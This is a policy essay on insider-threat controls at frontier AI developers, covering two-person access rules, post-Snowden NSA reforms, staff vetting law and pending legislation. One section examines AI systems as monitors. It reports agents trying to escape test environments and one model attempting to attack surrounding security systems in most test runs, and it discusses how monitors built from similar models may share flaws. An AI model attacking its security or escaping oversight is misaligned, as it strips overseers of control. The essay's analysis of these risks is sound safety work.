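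Starting a large training run is a single decision, so a second person with the right knowledge could first check that the computers are properly isolated. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold after the Hugging Face attack and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. But a run can continue for weeks while the model changes, so approval at the start is little assurance that the run is still safe later, and a person or an automated system has to keep monitoring it.

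Widening access to an unreleased model creates more insiders, and an example from OpenAI shows why it is worth doing slowly. OpenAI let a limited group use, under monitoring, an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. When it saw unwanted behavior that its earlier tests had missed, it paused access. It restored access after writing new tests and strengthening the safeguards. If the whole company had been using the model, the same behavior would have had many more chances to cause harm.

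Two-person review does not suit everyday prompting. Suppose 1,000 employees each send 50 requests a day and a colleague spends 30 seconds reviewing each one. That takes about 417 hours a day, the full working time of 52 people. If one request in a million were harmful, each reviewer would see one about every four years, and hardly any of them would still be paying attention.

Anthropic has seen a milder version of this. Its employees use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer and often need a person's approval before running a command. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people grow careless. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

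### The NSA after Snowden

The nearest precedent in computing is the National Security Agency's (NSA) response after Edward Snowden, a system administrator working for one of its contractors, gave secret files to journalists in 2013. Packet Storm reports that he took 1.5 million files between August 2012 and May 2013. Like weapons technicians, system administrators need wide access to do their jobs and understand the protections well enough to get around them.

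The NSA responded with 40 measures that it called Secure the Net. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit that Congress ordered, covered seven of them. One was two-person access control over data centers and machine rooms, according to SC Magazine. Others were meant to reduce the number of people with privileged access and the number allowed to move data on removable media, and to oversee what privileged users did.

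Government Executive (2017) listed two-person control among four measures that the NSA had implemented. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) was closer to the audit in describing the four as implemented or partially implemented. According to the audit text published by the National Security Archive, the NSA had effectively implemented two of them, a new model for system administration and a count of the administrators, and had made progress on the other two. Two-person control was therefore only partly in place three years after Snowden's leaks.

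The auditors found that the NSA had no guidance on managing keys and did not consistently secure server racks and other sensitive equipment. Motherboard reports that this was true at three facilities, including the agency's new data center in Utah. Requiring two people to enter a machine room together does little if either can open a cabinet while the other is at the far end of the aisle. The Air Force avoids this problem by asking whether a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, wherever the partner was.

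The NSA did worst on the measures that would have limited another Snowden most directly. It did not effectively reduce the number of privileged users or of people allowed to transfer data, and it had not fully installed the technology to monitor privileged users. According to *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says*, a press report copied to the Infowarrior mailing list, the agency had kept its access lists in spreadsheets that became corrupted. It revoked people's access and made them reapply, but the number with access hardly fell.

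Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, replied that the agency could not feasibly eliminate all insider risk and had made extensive progress in a short time. The auditors had looked at only seven of the 40 measures, so he may have been right about the rest. Judging by the order in which the work was done, it was easier to control entry to a room than to take access away from people who were used to having it. But an administrator can copy files over a network without entering the machine room, so two-person control of the room could not be enough.

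### What developers and rules now require

In July 2023, Anthropic argued for two-person control in *Frontier Model Security*. Under its proposed design, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and receive it only for a limited time. Anthropic said major technology companies already worked this way.

Anthropic applied two-person control to model weights in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections for its more capable models. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. By February 2026, the requirement for a second employee also covered other sensitive resources.

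Anthropic does not claim that this makes the weights safe from its own trusted staff. That same May, it changed a footnote in its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of the security standard. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them, so the exclusion covers everyone who could use the two-person procedure. Anthropic kept the exclusion in February 2026 and said that defending against such people would take more investment than it had made so far.

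The military designed its two-person rule to guard against dishonest insiders, whom Anthropic leaves out. Anthropic says its own rule is meant to make it harder for an attacker who has taken over one employee's account to reach the weights. That is worth doing, since stolen passwords are common. The second approver probably deters some dishonest employees too, but Anthropic does not rely on that deterrence.

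There have also been ways around the procedure. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls among its next steps. In a post on 31 August 2026, it reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. This suggests that some accounts still have the standing access that the 2023 design would have eliminated.

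Two-person control is also more complicated when outside companies run the models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude on their cloud services. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at those three companies. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access and protections against insiders. But an approver employed by a partner would be poor protection if the partner itself were behind the theft.

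OpenAI's published commitments are less specific about who must approve access. In 2025 OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access to its systems or models without its direct approval, which one person could give. Its August 2026 controls concern Astra, then an upcoming model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger encryption of the weights.

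Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI added that it had reduced standing privileges, that a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold, and that it was moving safety work to the new environments first. Neither post mentions approval by a second person, though OpenAI may require it without saying so. The emphasis on containing the model makes sense after an attack carried out by models, but it gives less assurance against misuse by an employee with legitimate access.

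In 2024 RAND, the think tank where Fred Iklé studied accidental detonations in the 1950s, published a report on securing model weights that gave the industry a scale of security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, places the leading companies at about level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not nation-states. That rating seems too high where insiders are concerned, given Anthropic's exclusion of some of them. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses the same scale to recommend security levels for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities. Each level sets a target for a whole security program, so it doesn't determine which acts need two people.

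The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes into more detail. It is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Developers that sign it agree to track where they store a model's weights, prevent unauthorized copying to devices they do not manage, and restrict physical access to data centers to people who need it, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They must also run background checks on staff who could reach the weights. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that each developer must name the threats its security should withstand, including insiders. These measures limit who gets access, but they do not require a second person to approve each use of it. Tracking every copy resembles the signed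 custody record that the Air Force dropped for bomber weapons before the Minot flight.

### How far the comparison holds

An inventory count will eventually reveal a stolen warhead, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the originals stay in place. The developer also can't get the model back by catching the thief, who may have passed on more copies. This makes it more important to stop the copying while it is happening.

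The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. They can take up several terabytes, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold them. At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which would give security staff a good chance to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten them over time. In 2024, it had also planned to plant fake weights among the real ones. These would work somewhat like the Air Force's seals, since any access to them would reveal unauthorized entry.

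A weapons team stays together until the weapon is secure, but someone who approves access to weights can read the reason given and return to other work without seeing what the colleague does afterward. This approval is closer to the wing commander's signature on a missile movement than to having a partner at the warhead. It can stop a request that makes no sense, but an employee with a believable reason can still misuse the access alone until it expires. To copy the military's rule properly, a developer would need someone to watch the session, or software that lets the employee do only what the request described.

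Approvers may also start approving requests out of habit, because most will be legitimate. An approver from the same team may share the requester's assumptions, so the two checks would not be independent. A developer's security staff could test how careful approvers are by sending false requests with plausible but wrong reasons and counting how many get through. This would be far easier than it would be for the Air Force to run a similar test by planting faults in training warheads.

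People also have to know what they are handling. The crews at Minot believed the missiles were disarmed and skipped the check that would have revealed their mistake. In the July evaluations, Anthropic's models had similarly been told they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor the model in real time, checks that do not depend on anyone's belief that the environment is sealed.

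The labels developers put on their models have the same problem. OpenAI's strictest controls apply to Astra and to cyber work, and it concluded only on the evening of 6 August that Astra might be critical. The model had presumably been about as dangerous the day before. After Minot, the Defense Science Board recommended controls for every missile that could carry a warhead, whether or not it was believed to be carrying one. The equivalent would be to put every new leading model under the strictest controls until tests justify relaxing them. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it applied its level 3 protections before determining whether the model needed them. But some harmless models will then be slow to work with, as OpenAI's paused projects were.

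Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026. It works on a running model, so it would not reveal that someone had copied the weights. But it could show an employee that he was using a more dangerous model than he thought.

Finally, the people at the top may be able to set the rule aside. The President can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, but cannot easily change a warhead maintenance crew's daily procedures. An AI company's chief executive might be able to order an exception for an urgent project or rewrite the policy. Anthropic changed its insider footnote openly, but it did not need an outsider's permission. The Defense Department, by contrast, writes the rules that the services' weapons crews follow.

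Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, says the company's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over company actions and can halt a release. Its members could stop a reckless decision if they learned of it in time and were willing to object. That resembles one launch center's power to inhibit another's launch. A stronger arrangement would require an outsider's consent before the company grants an exception.

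Enforcing the rule with software can make quiet exceptions harder, because an executive can tell a guard to look away but would need somebody to change the program. Developers should therefore require two people for changes to the approval system. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to code that protects its weights and security systems, along with signatures showing who made each change. To save time, it has Claude help review routine changes.

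### Could an AI agent be the second person?

An AI agent could easily meet some of the Air Force's requirements for a member of a two-person team. A developer can give it the rules, assign it to a task, and keep it watching at any hour. It would be harder for the agent to detect a wrong act promptly, stop it, and be reliable enough for certification.

Some evidence suggests that AI can detect wrong acts. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.5 to look for harmful actions by its coding agents. In an early trial, the model caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks that Anthropic had written to be subtle, and nearly all of the attacks in three smaller sets. These results are good compared with those of hospital double-checks, but an older model wrote parts of the simulations, and a skilled employee would try harder to hide. Anthropic later built a separate monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape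 a test environment before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This monitor meets the duty to take immediate steps better than many people would.

OpenAI estimates that its AI monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, while a two-person rule for prompting would double the work.

An AI falls short on reliability. The PRP's certifying officials can review years of a person's conduct, while a new model has only its test results. Some of these are encouraging. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of attempts. Astra never did, and it never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused its request. But OpenAI built one of these tests around the Hugging Face attack, so a perfect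 score is weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that its models are not perfectly aligned, meaning that they do not always behave as intended.

Copies of the same model are an even bigger problem. Pairing people at random works because two saboteurs rarely end up on the same team. If a model would help an employee steal weights, every copy of it probably would too, so pairing two copies gives no more protection than using one. Anthropic often uses a different version of Claude to monitor Claude, which is better than using an identical copy, but the versions come from the same company and have similar training, so they may share the same flaws. A model from another developer would be more independent, though few companies would want a competitor's system monitoring their most secret work.

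The military also bars people who have studied how to defeat a weapon's protections from joining a two-person team. Anthropic has its unreleased models try to break out of its sandboxes so that it can fix the weaknesses, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Both companies would then be trusting their security to models that know how to defeat it. They may have little choice, since people can't search for flaws as quickly, but they could at least keep the models that search for flaws from approving access.

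People still have to act on what the AI reports, and they sometimes make mistakes. Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged flawed training environments, but some human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer. Its coding monitor raises about 10,000 flags a week, which other software reduces to summaries and about 20 full transcripts for a researcher to read. OpenAI has a better rule for the most serious alerts. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. By contrast, the Air Force's missile timer means a launch may go ahead if nobody acts for 30 minutes.

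In decisions about weights, an AI would probably work best as an extra check that can refuse a request but cannot approve one. Two people would still have to agree. A model that was unreliable, or that someone had tampered with, could then delay work but could not give anyone access. The two people might check less carefully because they expect the AI to catch whatever they miss, which is the risk Sagan described with guards.

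## Screening and monitoring staff who can reach unreleased AI models

Requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights helps only if those people are reliable. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

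Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. His lawyer points out in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that prosecutors charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. In the other recent case, a jury found a former Google engineer guilty in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

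Neither man is accused of taking model weights, but each had the kind of ordinary staff access that the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) exists to control. A private developer can't copy that program in full. The military can read its members' medical files and order them into other jobs, while employment law gives companies much less power.

### Posts and background checks

The short list of graded posts is the easiest part of a personnel reliability program for an AI company to copy, since the company can decide for itself who needs access to what. Technical knowledge is common at an AI company, so critical posts would mainly cover people who can copy weights, change the approval system or switch off the safeguards on an unreleased model. Data center technicians and guards could hold something like controlled posts.

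OpenAI's controls have apparently been much looser than those for nuclear weapons. Five people familiar with the matter told NDTV that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects, and that employees had been warning its leaders about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and that its recent actions showed the program was working.

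Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Limiting screening to a short list of critical posts would partly address this concern, because it would slow down only the people in those posts. It would also reduce false alarms. A method that wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal people would flag about 250 in a company of 5,000, but only 10 among 200 people in critical posts.

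American law allows background checks on candidates for these jobs. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must tell a candidate in writing and get permission before buying a report on them, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally bars employers from asking about criminal records until they have made a conditional offer. It also limits credit reports to certain jobs, including those with access to valuable trade secrets.

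The European Union is stricter about criminal records. Under Article 10 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer may process them only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorizes it. The EU's Code of Practice includes background checks, but it is voluntary, so it is probably not the kind of law Article 10 requires. A developer therefore has to find authorization in the law of each country where it hires.

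These checks can find convictions, debts and false credentials, but they are poor at finding spies. The contact prosecutors describe in Alfozan's case would not appear in a credit file or a court record. Intelligence agencies are more likely to know about such contact, which is the best argument for involving the government.

### Citizenship

Some people want to screen by nationality instead. Humans First, a group that campaigns for more control over AI, has called foreign nationals at AI companies a national security threat, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. American developers would lose many of their researchers if they excluded foreign nationals, because China supplies much of the world's top AI talent.

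They would also often break the law. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, employers may not reject or dismiss American citizens, refugees, people granted asylum or, in most cases, permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. People on temporary visas do not have this protection, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by national origin against any employee, including in the assignment of work. A company therefore couldn't decide on its own to keep Chinese-born Americans away from its model weights. In the EU, employers may not turn down citizens of other member states because of their nationality.

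The government has more room to act. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks (Homeland Security Newswire, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 2026).

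*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) favors a clear, published government framework for vetting people according to the sensitivity of their access. It argues that this would let companies keep recruiting the world's best researchers. It also identifies a problem specific to unreleased models. Someone who tests a model's knowledge of chemical weapons may receive information that export rules control, even if those rules don't control the model itself.

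A nationality rule would also not have covered the most recent suspect. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

### Health, drugs and lie detectors

The PRP's medical review would be hard for a private American employer to copy. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer. After the offer, it may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has one. Once someone is working, it may require an examination only if the examination is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act, generally takes that to mean the employer needs objective evidence that a medical condition is impairing the person's work or making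 them dangerous to others.

The commission accepts periodic examinations for some public safety jobs, such as firefighting, and a developer could argue that guarding dangerous models is similar. No developer is publicly known to have tried this argument. The act defines danger in terms of the health or safety of others, and the theft of a model fits that definition less clearly than a fire does.

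The Energy Department can require yearly psychological interviews of contractors' staff at the weapons laboratories because its Human Reliability Program is based on a federal regulation. An employer accused of violating the Americans with Disabilities Act can defend itself by showing that another federal law or regulation required what it did. No such regulation covers AI developers, so they could not adopt this part of the program until the government issued one.

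It isn't clear that AI companies should medically screen these staff. A technician on a sedative can drop a warhead, but drowsiness is unlikely to make an engineer steal a model, and software can block many of the mistakes a drowsy engineer does make. The main reason for medical screening would therefore be to predict deliberate misuse, which it does badly. It would also be difficult in the EU, where the GDPR generally prohibits employers from processing health data, with exceptions such as assessments of someone's capacity to work that are made under professional secrecy.

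Drug tests are easier to defend legally in the United States than medical examinations, because the Americans with Disabilities Act does not count a test for illegal drugs as one. But California protects most employees who use cannabis off duty, except in jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance, and its courts have been wary of random testing outside safety-sensitive jobs. Debt or blackmail over drugs might lead someone to sell secrets, but a developer can check for theft more directly by looking for unexplained copying.

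The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally bars private employers from requiring or even suggesting that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test. A narrow exception allows testing to investigate a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must reasonably suspect the employee and give the reasons in writing before the test. Even then, the employer may not dismiss someone because of the test alone.

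The act also lets the federal government polygraph employees of Defense Department contractors for counterintelligence purposes, so an agency could, in principle, test a contractor's engineers even though their employer could not. Developers have little reason to welcome this loophole, because such tests flag many loyal people. The EU has no general ban on polygraphs at work, but employers there would struggle to rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse.

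### Reports, monitoring and suspension

Developers have started training staff to recognize spies. OpenAI has presented employees with a scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends them at a playground and asks about their work. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, according to Mint. Companies are also recruiting from intelligence agencies, which *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) presents as a response to foreign spying. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, has been on OpenAI's board since 2024, and Anthropic has added a former deputy director of the CIA to its national security advisory council.

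Training of this kind mostly concerns approaches from outsiders. The PRP also requires staff to report their own problems and their colleagues' behavior. A developer could require staff to report suspicious approaches, shared passwords and attempts to get around an approval. It should not require reports on colleagues' medication or moods, because that would invite claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act and the GDPR. This narrower duty might catch conduct like that in the Google case. According to the 2024 indictment, another employee scanned the engineer's badge at the office while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

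Even a narrow duty will miss a lot, as the PRP's duty did at Malmstrom. But an AI company has an advantage over a missile base, because computers can record every access to the weights, while a warhead has no record of who has touched it. Developers can therefore rely less on judgments of character and more on records of what people did, provided those people cannot edit the records.

American employers have wide freedom to monitor their own computer systems, though some states require notice. In Europe, the GDPR requires employers to assess the risks of large-scale monitoring before it starts. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that courts must consider whether an employer gave advance notice and whether a less intrusive method was available. In Germany, elected works councils have a say in technical systems that can monitor staff. A log of who opened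 a model's weights should pass these tests more easily than software that reads everyone's messages.

Suspension without blame should suit an AI company well, because an administrator can withdraw an engineer's access in minutes and restore it just as quickly, while the engineer keeps working on something else. The company should keep paying the person in full, including any shares that vest during the suspension, or the suspension will look like a punishment. It would also need to suspend people fairly often for minor reasons, such as an unexplained login from abroad, so that a suspension does not mark someone as a suspect.

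Developers could also publish yearly figures on how many people hold critical posts, how many were suspended and returned, the reasons, and the outcome of any appeals. These would be more informative than the military's old removal counts. The GDPR does not restrict anonymous statistics, but reporting three suspensions in a team of 40 may identify people. A small company could give the detailed figures to an auditor and publish only totals.

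### What governments have proposed

The American government has offered to help AI companies vet staff but has not required vetting. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the President told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships might include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum does not create a clearance for AI staff.

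Under an executive order from the same month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models, subject to "insider-risk" and other protections. These protections seem to concern the officials who would receive access more than developers' employees. The order also rules out using it to create a mandatory licensing system.

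Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the most relevant bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. It would apply to companies that hold or seek Defense Department AI contracts totaling at least $100 million, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that these contractors would have to report their measures for vetting staff, controlling access and stopping insider threats. They would also have to report suspected theft or sabotage.

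*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require companies to report who has access to model weights. Companies would recertify their reports at least every 90 days and report national security incidents within 72 hours. They would also have to describe their vetting, but the bill would not set a standard for it. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June also proposed no binding standard. Its guidance would cover vetting and sort roles by sensitivity, much as the PRP does, but contractors would not have to follow it.

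This is a sensible first step, since the Pentagon can't judge these programs without knowing what they contain. But it depends on contracts, so a developer with no Pentagon business could train an equally dangerous model and owe no report. The bill was still in committee in October, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it, alone or inside another bill, before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Banks has also promoted a similar reporting duty as part of the annual defense bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

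None of the four commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 mentions screening staff. The leaders of six technology companies signed the accord, promising internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes all four commitments, which concern what models do. An auditor might still ask who can switch the controls off, but nothing in the text requires it.

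AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described the AI Responsibility Accord as voluntary in December. Democrats will control Congress from January and want new AI laws, but the President has resisted anything that might slow the industry. His interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, based on the 120 days given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

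### Would vetting make the models safer?

Banks made the supporters' case in an October letter to the Pentagon. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports his warning that a malicious insider could steal weights, reveal how the military uses AI, or plant backdoors in systems that American forces depend on. He accepted that the leading companies had security programs but thought they could not handle the threat alone. He is probably right about foreign intelligence services, because companies lack the government's information about them. Banks did not identify any new case at the companies working with the military, and the Google conviction he cited involved documents.

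A security consultant told Mint that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but one arrest doesn't show that, since the person caught could be the only one.

Critics worry first about losing talent. Researchers with offers from several countries may not wait months for an investigation, and those with relatives in China may expect to fail it. Khawam and Schnabel can fairly answer that companies already face a worse risk, since a sudden export order can cut off every foreign employee at once. Letting people start on less sensitive work during the check could address both concerns. The military does something similar with interim certification, though it allows those people near the weapons.

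If investigators treat family in China as a warning sign, they will mostly flag people of Chinese origin, nearly all of them loyal. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics complained that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. Investigators can reduce the harm by responding to a flag with only a closer look at access logs, but colleagues tend to notice who is being checked.

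The most serious objection to vetting is that it could silence people who raise safety concerns. A developer that copied the PRP's standards on attitude and loss of confidence could remove a researcher for arguing that the company should not train its next model. When the Air Force removed Major Hering for questioning launch orders, it could argue that a crew's hesitation would weaken deterrence. An AI developer has no comparable need for staff who never hesitate, and the people it employs to find dangers need to be willing to report them.

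*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. The allegation may be entirely justified, but colleagues who see safety researchers lose their jobs over confidentiality may still keep their own worries to themselves. That would also be bad for security, since OpenAI's own employees were the ones who warned about its lax access controls.

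The law gives dissenters some protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars developers from retaliating against employees who handle critical safety risks and report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower directive explicitly counts suspension as retaliation, and the AI Act extends the directive to reports that the act has been violated. These rules do much less for someone who has reported nothing specific but whose manager finds him negative.

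Suspension without blame may even make the problem worse, because a manager who wants to sideline a critic would not have to prove misconduct. Developers should drop any test of attitude and judge people by conduct, such as unexplained copying or lying about contacts. If they suspend someone who has recently raised a safety concern, an outsider should review the decision within days. A dishonest employee could raise a concern just to get this review, but he would stay suspended in the meantime.

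### Who would certify, and who would watch the certifier

At an AI company, the nearest equivalent to a squadron commander is a team's manager, who also knows the people being judged but might be tempted to overlook a worrying sign in order to finish a model. A head of security would be less tempted, but would hardly know most of the staff and might be too cautious, as Air Force commanders were when they feared inspectors. It would be better for the manager to report what they see and the head of security to decide, with both giving their reasons in writing.

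The board committee required by the accord could review these decisions, including decisions to certify, which the military's reviewing officials do not routinely check. Nakasone, who is on the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, presumably knows more about clearances than most directors. Appeals should go to someone the company does not employ, as they do for the Energy Department's contractors.

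The government has no product to launch, but it has its own disputes with the companies, so it may not be a neutral certifier either. In October, the Pentagon and Anthropic were still disputing limits on the military use of Claude, and the Pentagon had left Anthropic out of its May agreements with eight other companies. If officials could deny clearances to Anthropic's engineers, they could punish the company without mentioning the dispute. It would be safer for agencies to supply information and for the company to decide whom to certify, with an independent appeal against both.

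None of this deals with the head of a company, who could demand access himself or order a security chief to approve someone. An example came in November at Nvidia, whose chips most developers depend on. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that chief executive Jensen Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board had reportedly been preparing to remove him, but it reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied it directly.

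An affair does not show that Huang gave anything away, and Nvidia's board may have had good reasons to want him back. Even so, a junior technician in the PRP with a similar contact would probably have lost access to the weapons until somebody had investigated. A developer could include its chief executive in the program on the same terms as everyone else, but somebody would still need the power to suspend the executive's access and keep it suspended under pressure. Neither the accord nor the Senate bill would give anyone that power.
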